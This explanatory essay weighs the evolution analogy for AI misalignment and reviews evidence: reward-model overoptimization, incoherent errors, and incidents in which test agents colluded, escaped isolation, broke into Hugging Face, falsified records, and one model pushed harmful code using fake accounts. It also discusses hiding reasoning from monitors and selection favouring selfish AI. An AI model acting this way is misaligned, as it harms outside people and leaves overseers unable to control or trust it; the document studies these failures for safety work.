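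Companies train each new model from scratch, which looks like the same kind of waste, but reusing all the earlier work would save only a modest amount of computing power, far less than a factor of 100,000. This is because each leading model uses much more computing power than the one before. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11 per cent as much as the latest.

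Pope writes that to repeat the human jump, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose own objective did not include human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and let it run without supervision. Pope compares this to a car company that uses landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers learn nothing about the risks of their own designs when that company's cars explode.

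Pope also objects to using humans as evidence about goals. A modern child's brain learns from modern food, screens and schools, not from the environment in which humans evolved, so the right comparison is between two training runs on different data. The usual argument instead treats people as a system that evolution trained in one environment and then released into another. People fear that a finished AI system will change its behaviour when it meets new inputs, and Pope concludes that the human case is not an example of this.

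This second objection is less decisive than the first. It gives a good reason not to use humans to estimate how a fixed model will behave after release. But if AI systems go on learning while people use them, the difference between a trained system and a fresh training run becomes less clear. The calculation about culture concerns only the speed of the jump. A system's goals could turn out to be wrong even if its abilities grew gradually, so Soares's worry about goals doesn't depend on his being right about speed.

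Pope doesn't rule out a fast rise in AI abilities. AI systems could take over more of the research that improves them, or could seek out new training data, for instance by running biological experiments much faster than human scientists. Pope expects either process to be less abrupt than the jump in human abilities and easier to study in advance.

He also expects alignment techniques to keep working after such advances. He lists eight techniques, including training on human feedback, and eleven recent advances in ability, such as better ways to balance a model's size against its amount of data, and doesn't expect any of the advances to break any of the techniques. The main exception is research into a model's internal structure, which may need new tools for each new design. He thinks letting a model choose its own training data is riskier, because a model gets its values mostly from its data,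 and repeated rounds of training on its own output could change those values in unexpected ways.

### Whether AI training now has a similar gap

AI training has changed since Pope wrote. Models now often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, trying ideas and abandoning the ones that fail. Much of what a model works out this way is lost when the task ends, as an animal's learning is lost when it dies.

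Suppose a developer runs 1,000 attempts between adjustments to the model, and the model writes 50,000 words of reasoning in each attempt. The model then writes 50 million words per outer step. Pope's figure of 1.2 billion brain adjustments per generation is only about 24 times larger, though a word of reasoning and an adjustment to a brain are very different units.

The resemblance is still partial. When an attempt succeeds, gradient descent makes each step of the reasoning that led to it more likely, so some of the learning is kept. Developers can also read the reasoning, though it may leave out things that influenced the answer. And they can save good solutions and train the next model on them, which is a kind of culture. Because they already do this and can gradually do more of it, there may not be much discarded learning left for a single discovery to recover.

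Long reasoning is a bigger problem for the argument about detailed feedback. A model learning to predict text gets a correction on every word, but a model graded only pass or fail gets at most one bit of information about an attempt that may be 50,000 words long. This is closer to natural selection, where the feedback on a whole life is how many descendants it leaves. In *The Standard Analogy*, Simplicia thinks a little reinforcement learning is fairly safe if most of a model's ability comes from imitating human text, but grants that it would be more dangerous if the core abilities came from reinforcement learning. Her argument therefore gets weaker as developers rely more on reinforcement learning for new abilities.

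AI-run research is another way for discoveries to accumulate across generations of systems. Unlike early human culture, it lets the systems redesign the learner itself, which humans have never been able to do with their own brains. Pope treats this difference as a reason to set human history aside, but it could equally be a reason to think human history understates what might happen.

Another version of the comparison doesn't depend on discarded learning. In it, a designer gives early humans their drives and their ability to learn, leaves for 100,000 years, and returns to find cities, contraception and video games. After a second absence of the same length, she would probably be even more surprised, although culture had started long before she left. People produce new ideas, judge which ones hold up, and build on those. Each round gives people with the same drives options they never had before.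 An AI that could do this by itself might surprise its developers in the same way, however efficiently they had trained it.

On this version of the comparison, whether training an AI resembles natural selection depends on how much the AI learns and invents without supervision. If people check each new idea and give feedback on it, the AI's behaviour has little chance to drift. In early 2025, it was reasonable to say that people supplied most of the judgement when they worked with a language model. That has become less true as AI agents have taken on longer tasks with less help.

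The imaginary designer made her task harder by going away. Developers can watch a system while it runs, which is probably their most important advantage over her. Testing before release is a smaller advantage, because nobody can test how a system will respond to ideas it hasn't generated yet.

Optimists reverse Soares's claim by arguing that people often know what they want long before they know how to get it. Most people, for example, don't know how to make a deadly new virus but are firmly against anyone doing so. An AI that has learned such preferences could apply them to powers that neither it nor its teachers have yet. This is a good reason to expect an AI's knowledge of human wishes to keep up with its abilities. But optimists are assuming that its motivation to act on those wishes would keep up as well, which is the point in dispute.

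### Breeding and growing up as rival comparisons

Many critics think selective breeding is a better comparison than natural selection, because breeders and developers both choose the surroundings and decide what to reward. In *The Standard Analogy*, Simplicia expects that dogs bred for intelligence as well as loyalty would still be roughly loyal when they began to surpass people. In a more careful version of the argument, humans are bred to be friendly and to accept correction, and the cleverest of the friendly ones run the programme in each generation. They would probably be friendly across the range of abilities that people have today. The method might eventually fail, but perhaps only at abilities far beyond that range.

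Friendly dogs with superhuman powers might still be a disaster. They could decide they would be happier with ideal owners they designed themselves, and replace us. A breeder would have many generations to notice this tendency and select against it, if it showed before the dogs became powerful.

Doomimir replies with cases where breeding went wrong, including the aggressive hens. In another case, experimenters selected insects for small populations, hoping they would restrain their own breeding, but got insects that ate larvae. Simplicia answers that such results surprise only a breeder who hasn't thought carefully about what the selection rewards. That is easier to say after the experiment, but it does suggest a remedy, such as Muir's change to which birds lived together.

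The tiger's colour provides a more direct answer to the breeding comparison. Tigers are bright orange, but their prey can't easily tell orange from green, so selection never penalised a colour that humans easily spot among green leaves. Developers may similarly overlook a feature of an AI that their tests don't measure, and discover it only when it matters. Breeders produced pugs that struggle to breathe even though they began with an animal whose body and instincts they knew, whereas developers begin with random numbers.

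The tiger example shows that unmeasured features can vary, but not how much they will. Training seems to favour simple solutions that fit the data, which rules out many of the strange possibilities. Simplicia's favourite example is a small network that researchers trained on a type of arithmetic. They found that it had learned a real method for doing the sums, not a list of answers. Doomimir accepts such results for arithmetic but denies that they carry over to goals, because a system's behaviour in new situations depends on the particular data, the training method and the situations themselves.

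Simplicity can also favour the wrong answer. "Go to red things" may well be simpler than "go to doors", in which case every training run would produce an agent that its developer didn't want. The problem would then be choosing the right data, not chance differences between runs. Yudkowsky and Soares write in their book that a powerful AI's preferences might come out differently if developers ran the same training twice. Studies have found more regularity than that suggests, since separately trained networks often arrive at similar internal representations. Regular results are easier to study and correct.

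The two characters also disagree about how precisely an AI's goals must be specified. Doomimir supposes that it takes 100 bits of information to pick out goals compatible with a survivable future, so only about one in 10³⁰ possible goals would qualify. He thinks current methods might supply a few of those bits. Simplicia suspects that a rough match would preserve much of what people value. The comparison with evolution can't settle this, because it doesn't show how wide the range of acceptable goals is.

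The other rival comparison is with learning within a lifetime. A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that a child's brain, like a language model, starts out partly random, learns by prediction and reward, and takes in a lot of language. In this comparison, the outer objective is the brain's built-in reward system and the inner goals are the values a person grows up with. Pope also considers this comparison more informative than the one with evolution, though he thinks that is a very low bar.

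People's values differ from their built-in rewards, often in ways that others welcome. Someone who knows that a drug would give intense pleasure may refuse it for the sake of their family. So a gap between a reward and a learned goal isn't always harmful. But some children learn to look obedient while adults are watching and do as they like afterwards. Parents can't choose what a child's brain finds rewarding, which may include bullying or lying, whereas developers can choose the reward used to train an AI. That choice is the main thing that the comparison with breeding captures and the comparison with childhood leaves out.

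Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't depend on the fine details of natural selection, because they think any method that grows a mind without designing it will run into complications of this kind. In *The Standard Analogy*, Doomimir also accepts that the two processes differ but thinks the differences don't affect his conclusion. He relies on evolution because it is the only known case of an optimiser producing a general intelligence. Dog breeding and child-rearing support the milder conclusion that training works imperfectly and has partly predictable results. But breeders have never made an animal cleverer than themselves, and children grow up with human brains, so neither case shows what happens to trained goals in a much more capable mind.

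### Comparisons and direct evidence

The comparison with natural selection may no longer be useful, because researchers can now study AI systems directly. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes this case with an example about war. Most wars cause fewer than a million casualties, which is a sensible starting point for a guess about the next war. But it would be absurd to estimate the casualties of the Russo-Ukrainian war from that fact, because even poor direct evidence about that war is much better. The essay grants that in 2005 a broad comparison with evolution may have been a reasonable part of anyone's best guess about AI.

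*Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* tests the comparison by asking what else it gets right.

In that discussion, one participant lists several parallels between AI training and evolution. For example, researchers can often add together the changes that teach a model two different tasks and get a model that does both, much as an organism with the gene variants for two unrelated disorders often has both disorders. Another participant agrees that someone who knew nothing about AI training would do better to compare it to evolution than to a car or a rock, but thinks a fairly small amount of direct knowledge would be more useful than the comparison. Parallels that people find after seeing the results are also weaker evidence for the comparison than predictions made beforehand.

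The war example does not quite fit the dispute, because nobody has built the systems in question yet. Predicting how they will behave is more like predicting the next war. Evidence from the present war would certainly help, but how much would depend on how similar the two wars were.

Direct evidence replaces the comparison with natural selection only where the expected results depend on whether Soares is right, and he expects little trouble from models that haven't yet made a large jump in ability. Suppose someone's odds that he is right are 3 to 1, and that today's models should pass a certain test of good behaviour 90 per cent of the time if he is right and 95 per cent if he is wrong. A pass lowers the odds only to about 2.8 to 1, because it was likely either way. Now suppose that a later model makes the jump, and that its chance of passing is 30 per cent if he is right and 90 per cent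 if he is wrong. A pass would bring the odds down to about even.

Some defenders give up evolution as an argument and keep it as an illustration. A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes the underlying point without mentioning evolution. We can know that a complicated system scores well in training without knowing how it does so, and then nobody can confidently predict what it will do in unfamiliar situations without studying it further. Humans are one example of this, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

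In that form the argument is hard to dispute, but it supports uncertainty rather than a forecast of failure. A system whose behaviour in new situations is unknown might behave well in them. Soares's prediction that good behaviour will fail depends on his further claims that nothing pulls an AI's goals towards human wishes and that growing ability works against trained restraint. Developers can begin to test those claims. Pope suggested picking an alignment technique and an advance in ability at random from his two lists, then measuring whether the advance makes the technique less effective. The largest advances would give the most informative results, but they are also the most dangerous to test.

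## What AI systems have done in tests and in use

Suppose a delivery company puts an AI agent in charge of its lorries, tells it to keep them away from a school, and finds a lorry outside the school the next morning. Perhaps the company worded the rule badly, and a clearer rule will solve the problem. Perhaps the agent understood the rule but broke it to make a delivery when every other road was closed. The agent might be pursuing something other than deliveries, in which case it will keep breaking rules even when deliveries are easy. Or it may be erratic, and its next mistake will be unrelated to this one.

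People who disagree about the comparison with evolution also expect different failures from AI. Soares and Yudkowsky expect capable systems to skilfully pursue goals that nobody intended. Hubinger and colleagues describe how this could happen if a trained system searches for ways to reach its own objective. Optimists such as Pope expect systems to mostly do what their training taught them, with faults that developers can find and correct. A third group expects advanced AI to fail mainly by being erratic.

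The theorems about proxies suggest that optimising a flawed measure often helps at first and then does harm, whatever the system is pursuing. Researchers have tested this prediction on chatbots.

### How far a chatbot can chase a score

Developers who train a chatbot on human preferences can't ask a person about every answer it writes, so they often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They then train the chatbot to get high scores from the reward model, which is a proxy for people's judgement. Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when this training goes too far.

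Measuring the effect with real people would have taken a very large number of judgements. Gao and colleagues therefore used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. It labelled the examples, a proxy model learned from those labels, and the chatbot then optimised the proxy while the researchers tracked the gold score. They used reinforcement learning in some runs. In others the chatbot wrote several answers and the program kept the one that the proxy scored highest. With either method, too much optimisation eventually made the gold score worse. For reinforcement learning, the curve was:

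gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of a standard measure of how far the chatbot's answers have moved from its original ones. The constants α and β depend on factors such as the proxy model's size and the amount of data it learned from.

Suppose α is 1, β is 0.4 and the logarithm is natural. The gold score starts at 0, reaches 1 at a distance of 1, and peaks at about 1.8 at a distance of 4.5. It falls almost to 0 at a distance of 12 and to about −4 at 20, so the chatbot is much worse than before training. If a better proxy halved β to 0.2, the peak would move out to a distance of about 55, and the developer could train the chatbot much further before the gold score began to fall.

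Some later methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) found that the same formula fitted these methods well, with OpenAI's GPT-4 judging the answers in place of people. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length. Correcting for length didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse, so removing one known flaw from a proxy may not be enough.

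A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), calls this decline a "structural guarantee", which is a stronger claim than the experiments justify. The curve turned down for the models and distances that researchers tried, and the position of the peak varies. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues didn't find an explicit law for how the amount of preference data affects the curve.

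The experiments also measured the quality of answers, and a worse answer is much less serious than a catastrophe. Developers can show people a sample of answers and stop training when quality is near its peak. This works as long as people can judge the answers, which is harder when the output is a long piece of software or an agent's actions over several days.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

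A falling score doesn't tell us whether a system's mistakes have anything in common. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked into this by giving models the same tasks over and over, usually at least 30 times each. If a model makes the same mistake every time, its error is bias, which is what the steady pursuit of a wrong goal would produce. If its results are scattered, its error is variance. The two add up to the total:

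error = bias² + variance

"Error-incoherence" is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures have no consistent direction.

The tasks included science questions, repairs to real software, and questions about how the model would behave in situations relevant to safety. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 in several sizes. In all these settings, errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, the longer ones were still more incoherent, with nearly the same accuracy, so the difficulty of the question does not fully explain the pattern.

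The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal.

One problem with this conclusion is that the measure compares separate attempts without examining how organised each one was. Suppose a coding agent passes a test in 27 of 30 attempts. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, its average score is 0.9. The bias squared is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09, so its error-incoherence is 0.9. An agent that broke out of its test environment in 3 of 30 attempts would get the same figure, even if it had worked methodically towards escape each time. On a single pass-or-fail test, rare failures always count as mostly incoherent.

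The models are also from 2025. Most of the tasks had a known right answer and gave the model no reason to break a rule. In 2026, much stronger agents worked for days on tasks where breaking the rules looked useful.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent received a piece of software with a specified weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. The agents were told they would fail if they got the flag any other way. But an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were unintentionally impossible to solve using the specified weakness.

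OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and reached private data on its systems. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' records.

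The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. Within hours of starting to communicate, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they believed the program would read their records and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness. They therefore spent most of their effort looking for a way to fool it. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scoring program.

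The agents were wrong about the scorer. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI hadn't implemented that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. The attack didn't help their score. Optimising the real score would have led to ordinary cheating, but the agents did something much worse because they were optimising a score they had imagined.

The agents knew that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90 per cent of the agents active on the message board during the attack joined in. One refused after recognising the activity as malicious. Another kept using stolen access but decided not to shut down or delete machines. When an agent asked whether it could email a researcher for access to data, a second agent objected that this would be manipulation, and the first dropped the idea.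 The agents' scruples rarely changed what they did. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried.

Overall, the agents worked in a consistent direction for several days, which does not look like a collection of random errors. They divided the work among themselves and followed rules about who could change shared files. One passed its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and more computing budget left, and the newer agent then assigned work to hundreds of others. The agents also quarrelled and made mistakes. One announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead.

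The behaviour also resumed after an interruption. Earlier agents had set up a message board on the same internal system, and OpenAI erased the board on 6 July when it replaced that system for security reasons. By 8 July, a new group of agents had built another. Nobody had changed what the agents were trying to do, and the return of the behaviour shows the kind of robustness in Flint's definition of an optimising system.

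Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that would help the others. An agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't do this. Training may explain the behaviour, since one OpenAI researcher said the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate its cause.

Six months before the Hugging Face attack, a typical publicly documented case of reward hacking involved a single agent editing a test so that it would pass. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) says that, compared with those cases, the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks another jump of this size could give agents a motive to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company, and that they will probably be able to do so within six months.

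One reader suggests a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete a task, and that communicating and hiding information helped them do it. This may well be right, but it's only partly reassuring, because it is what we would expect from the instrumental convergence argument. Another reader asks why OpenAI didn't run the test on computers with no outside connection, which would have been a true constraint.

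The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long records, far too many to read themselves. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also taken part in the attack, and they made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. The investigators didn't have time to check the classification of motives in detail. About 7 per cent of the records also contained entries that the agents had falsified, though the cases the investigators found were small tests.

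### The test at the UK AI Security Institute

Later in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The task was again to retrieve a flag, this time from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

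In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted harmful code to a real software project unrelated to the test. It then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) states that the attempt caused no real-world harm but was a serious incident. Other models also misbehaved. Willison, a blogger, quotes the incident report, in which AISI counts 19 cases of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts at two challenges.

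During the run, Mythos 5 wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated. If it had good reason to think so, its behaviour resulted from a misunderstanding, and clearer information should have prevented it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). A model on a long task periodically writes a summary of its progress and continues from that. The researchers edited the summary from just before the harmful submission and let the model continue in a simulation where it could do no damage.

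The edits added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. With about four edits, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 edits. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. This is much better than the result with evidence alone, but poor for a firm limit. Developers would usually put such a rule in the original instructions, where it might have more effect.

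The model's mistakes also consistently favoured one conclusion. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the answers of the models they tested. All of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and therefore that the attack could go ahead, so these errors look like bias in Hägele and colleagues' terms. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and think the likely motive was to finish the task.

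Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about four earlier incidents in which its models attacked real systems during tests. The instructions had said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. In July, Anthropic said that the models had apparently mistaken real targets for simulated ones. In September, it withdrew that explanation and said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they had written.

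In one experiment behind this change, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs it had seen during its incident, one at a time and without the preceding work. The fresh copies were much more likely to recognise the outputs as signs of a real system. The model could evidently interpret the evidence correctly when no unfinished task depended on the answer.

### How common the behaviour is in tests

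Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Each scenario began with a hacking task and a summary of failed attempts at it. The researchers recorded how often a model tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the task, and what reasons it gave when it stopped before doing so.

| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason given for stopping |
|---|---|---|
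| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

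The two models that scored zero seem to have had different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly objected to the attack, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly found it too difficult. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's inclinations might therefore have attempted it, and OpenAI's later models did attempt it more often.

Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, which supports the optimists' view that developers can correct faults like this. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 per cent of its runs. Suppose a model recognises the test in 95 scenarios out of 100 and behaves perfectly in all of them, but attacks in one of the other five. It attacks in 1 per cent of all the scenarios, but in 20 per cent of those where it doesn't suspect a test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from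 better alignment and how much from awareness of the test.

In 89 per cent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the responses from its tools were fabricated. The results could therefore make it look worse than it is, since it might have behaved differently if it had thought the targets were real, though the attacks would have broken its instructions either way.

The rates also depend heavily on the scenario, so they are not fixed properties of the models. In Anthropic's replication, where the only solution lay outside the permitted targets, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent or less in AISI's scenarios.

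### Penalties and hidden behaviour

Much of this evidence comes from the reasoning that models write as they work. That reasoning is useful only if developers don't accidentally train the models to leave things out of it.

Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 50 out of 100 tasks and mentions it in its reasoning in 40 of those 50. Its developer then penalises every mention. The model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning them. If it still takes 50 shortcuts but now mentions only 10, mentions have fallen by three quarters, and anyone who looked only at the mentions would think the penalty was working well. Ofria's digital organisms evaded his test in much the same way.

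A model's reasoning can mislead a monitor even when it conceals nothing. Anthropic checked whether its monitoring programs would have caught three of its four incidents. One type, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's arguments that the targets were simulated. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, caught this behaviour reliably. This is a good reason to use more than one kind of monitor, including some that judge actions without relying on the model's explanations.

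Models may also answer differently when they think nobody is watching. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that it might have caused harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers. The agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to falsify their records, but almost always to deceive the scoring program. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of intent to deceive people, though they add that their search could have missed stronger examples.

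### Ordinary use

The incidents described here all happened in tests of hacking ability. More than a billion people use AI, and most of the time they ask a model for something it can do and it does roughly that. This is evidence against the idea that training produces systems whose goals have little to do with what their developers wanted. If models had such goals and acted on them whenever they could, people would notice odd behaviour in everyday tasks as well as in unusual tests.

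The largest search for such incidents covers tests and training, not conversations with users. Anthropic scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, which involved seven runs, and nothing else as severe. That is about one run in 69 million. AISI's rate, 9 runs in 43, is about 14 million times higher. The two searches used different standards of severity, but most of the difference must come from the conditions. Nearly all of Anthropic's records came from situations where a model had little opportunity or reason to attack anyone, whereas AISI's runs combined a difficult hacking task with an open internet connection and no safeguards.

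Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack, and that seems reasonable for present uses. But companies increasingly give agents long tasks with little supervision, and some of those tasks will turn out to be impossible. An agent that has to finish a report by Friday and can't get the data it needs is under some of the same pressure, even if nobody has told it to hack anything. Short conversations, even billions of successful ones, are weak evidence of how an agent will act in that situation.

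### What went wrong with the limits

Poor instructions were part of the cause. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. Nobody had told the model which systems it could attack. When researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. Clearer instructions would probably have prevented most of the damage in that case.

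It doesn't explain the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents understood the rule and discussed at length how to get round it. Excessive persistence fits better, because many of the agents had impossible tasks and looked for other ways to get a passing score. The agent that had organised much of the earlier work also seemed to lose interest in the attack after finding no connection between Hugging Face's systems and its own task. An agent pursuing access to other people's computers as an end in itself would have had no reason to lose interest. Anthropic likewise found no sign in its incidents that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks.

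Developers can act to reduce persistence. In Anthropic's fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other systems after trying and failing to abandon its task. It might have helped to give the model a reliable way to report that a task is impossible, or to reward it for stopping when only forbidden options remain.

The line between persistence and a wrong goal is not sharp. The developers wanted agents that complete tasks within certain limits, but some agents tried to complete them whatever the limits were. In effect, the limits worked like a fixed penalty rather than a constraint. That is a form of inner misalignment if training rewarded staying within the limits, and a flaw in the objective if it didn't. Either way, the resulting goal is much closer to what the developers wanted than the goals Yudkowsky and Soares warn about. A drive to finish the task is also less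 alarming than a lasting ambition, because it should end when the task does. However, some of the Hugging Face agents handed their unfinished projects to others, which makes this less reassuring.

Nobody has established where the drive came from. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect training that rewards completed tasks, but call their evidence indirect. Anthropic found biased reasoning in its training records, but it didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests training wasn't directly rewarding it. Adding more exercises in good conduct reduced it. Anthropic couldn't identify a single root cause, and has given METR access to its records for an independent investigation.

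It's also unclear how far the agents would have gone. Wijk and colleagues had no access to the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, so they couldn't run it again under different conditions. Their investigation didn't cover whether the model would have done something more harmful if that had looked useful.

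## Models of natural selection acting on AI systems

AI companies drop some models and build on others. If an agent that keeps trying earns more than one that stops to ask for help, its developer has a reason to run more copies of it and to base the next model on it. The persistence of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could become common in this way without anyone choosing it. Natural selection would then be acting on the AI systems themselves, so the argument would no longer depend on a comparison with living things.

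In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: variation, heredity, and differences in reproduction that depend on the variation. None of them requires genes. Suppose companies run 10,000 agents, and 100 of them have a trait that leads companies to copy them 5 per cent more often in each round of copying. After one round:

new share = old share × copying rate of the variant ÷ average copying rate

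In the first round, the variants' share rises from 1 per cent to about 1.05 per cent, which would be easy to miss. But the ratio of variants to other agents starts at 1 to 99 and grows by 5 per cent every round, so the variants pass half the population in round 95. That takes about 95 years if each round is a yearly product release, but only about four days if agents copy themselves every hour.

Whether a variant spreads depends as much on how reliably new copies inherit the trait as on the advantage it gives. If the advantage is 5% per round and retraining removes the trait from 5 in every 100 new copies, the variant's numbers change by a factor of 1.05 × 0.95, or 0.9975, each round, and it slowly dies out. Developers therefore don't have to remove the trait from every copy, as long as they remove it faster than it spreads.

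Today's AI industry meets all three conditions for natural selection to some degree. Lo and Zhao (2026) observe in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that families of models multiply through deployment and by passing their abilities to new models, vary through training, and compete for computing power, capital and attention. People still have considerable influence over which systems get money and computers. The dispute is about whether their choices will keep harmful traits rare.

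### Competition between developers

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that companies and armies will give AI agents more decisions and less supervision, because they would otherwise lose ground to rivals that do. He argues that the agents that spread furthest will tend to be selfish, meaning that they spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner, so a gene that made males spare all cubs wouldn't last long.

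In one of Hendrycks's examples, some companies tell their agents never to break the law, while others tell them not to get caught, which leaves them more options. Suppose each agent makes 100 decisions, each worth 1 unit of profit if it obeys the law, and breaking the law would earn 2 units in five of them. The strict agent earns 100 units. The lax agent breaks the law in those five decisions, obeys it in the other 95, and earns 105. If companies copy agents in proportion to their profits, this 5 per cent advantage takes the lax agent from 1 per cent of the population to a majority in 95 rounds.

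Law enforcement could reverse this. If inspectors catch one violation in ten and the fine is more than 10 units, breaking the law loses money on average and the strict agent spreads. Hendrycks includes regulation among his remedies, but he expects selfish agents to manipulate their overseers and make themselves hard to switch off. He also expects AI systems to take over the design of their successors, after which millions of generations could pass within a human lifetime.

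His conclusion depends on what "selfish" means. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, applies the word to any trait that expands AI influence at human expense. By that definition, an AI that helps people build a more intelligent but less understandable successor is selfish, and an AI that takes over somebody's job often is too. Selfish AI in this sense is almost certain to spread, because much useful automation qualifies, but that doesn't imply that the same systems would resist being switched off.

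### Domesticated and feral AI

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that the conditions don't specify who does the selecting. Blind selection favours self-preservation in nearly all circumstances. Breeders who kill dogs that bite people select against it, and Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI systems are domesticated by that test, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. Variation in AI is also less blind than in nature, since engineers plan their changes and borrow ideas from their competitors' models.

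Domestication doesn't guarantee safety, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could similarly select AI systems for killing. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich in rejecting the fear of AI domination, but predicts that selection for usefulness will produce flattery. It warns that an AI could confirm people's unrealistic beliefs and so make them more extreme.

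No single breeder controls a market, so competition might still produce outcomes nobody wants. Boudry and Friederich respond that flying became much safer while airlines competed. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. This example is weaker than it looks because the people who die in a plane crash are mostly the airline's own customers, whereas an agent that breaks the law for its owner's profit harms somebody else. The owner has little reason to object unless a court or regulator provides one. Boudry and Friederich do count regulation and liability among the pressures that made older technologies safe, but they grant that AI is harder to regulate than a nuclear reactor because it has so many uses and its workings are opaque.

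An intelligent agent might see what its breeders were selecting for and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an agent would already have to be selfish, so the hiding can't explain where selfishness comes from. They are right about a scheming agent, but selection can preserve a difference between tested and untested behaviour however it arose. Charles Ofria's digital organisms, for example, evaded his test without having any intentions.

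The domestication argument stops applying if AI systems copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing power and money. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral" and agree with Hendrycks that it could be a grave danger. They add that feral AIs might be clever enough to plan their own evolution, in which case selection still wouldn't be blind. This is not very reassuring for people, since the AIs would apply their own criteria.

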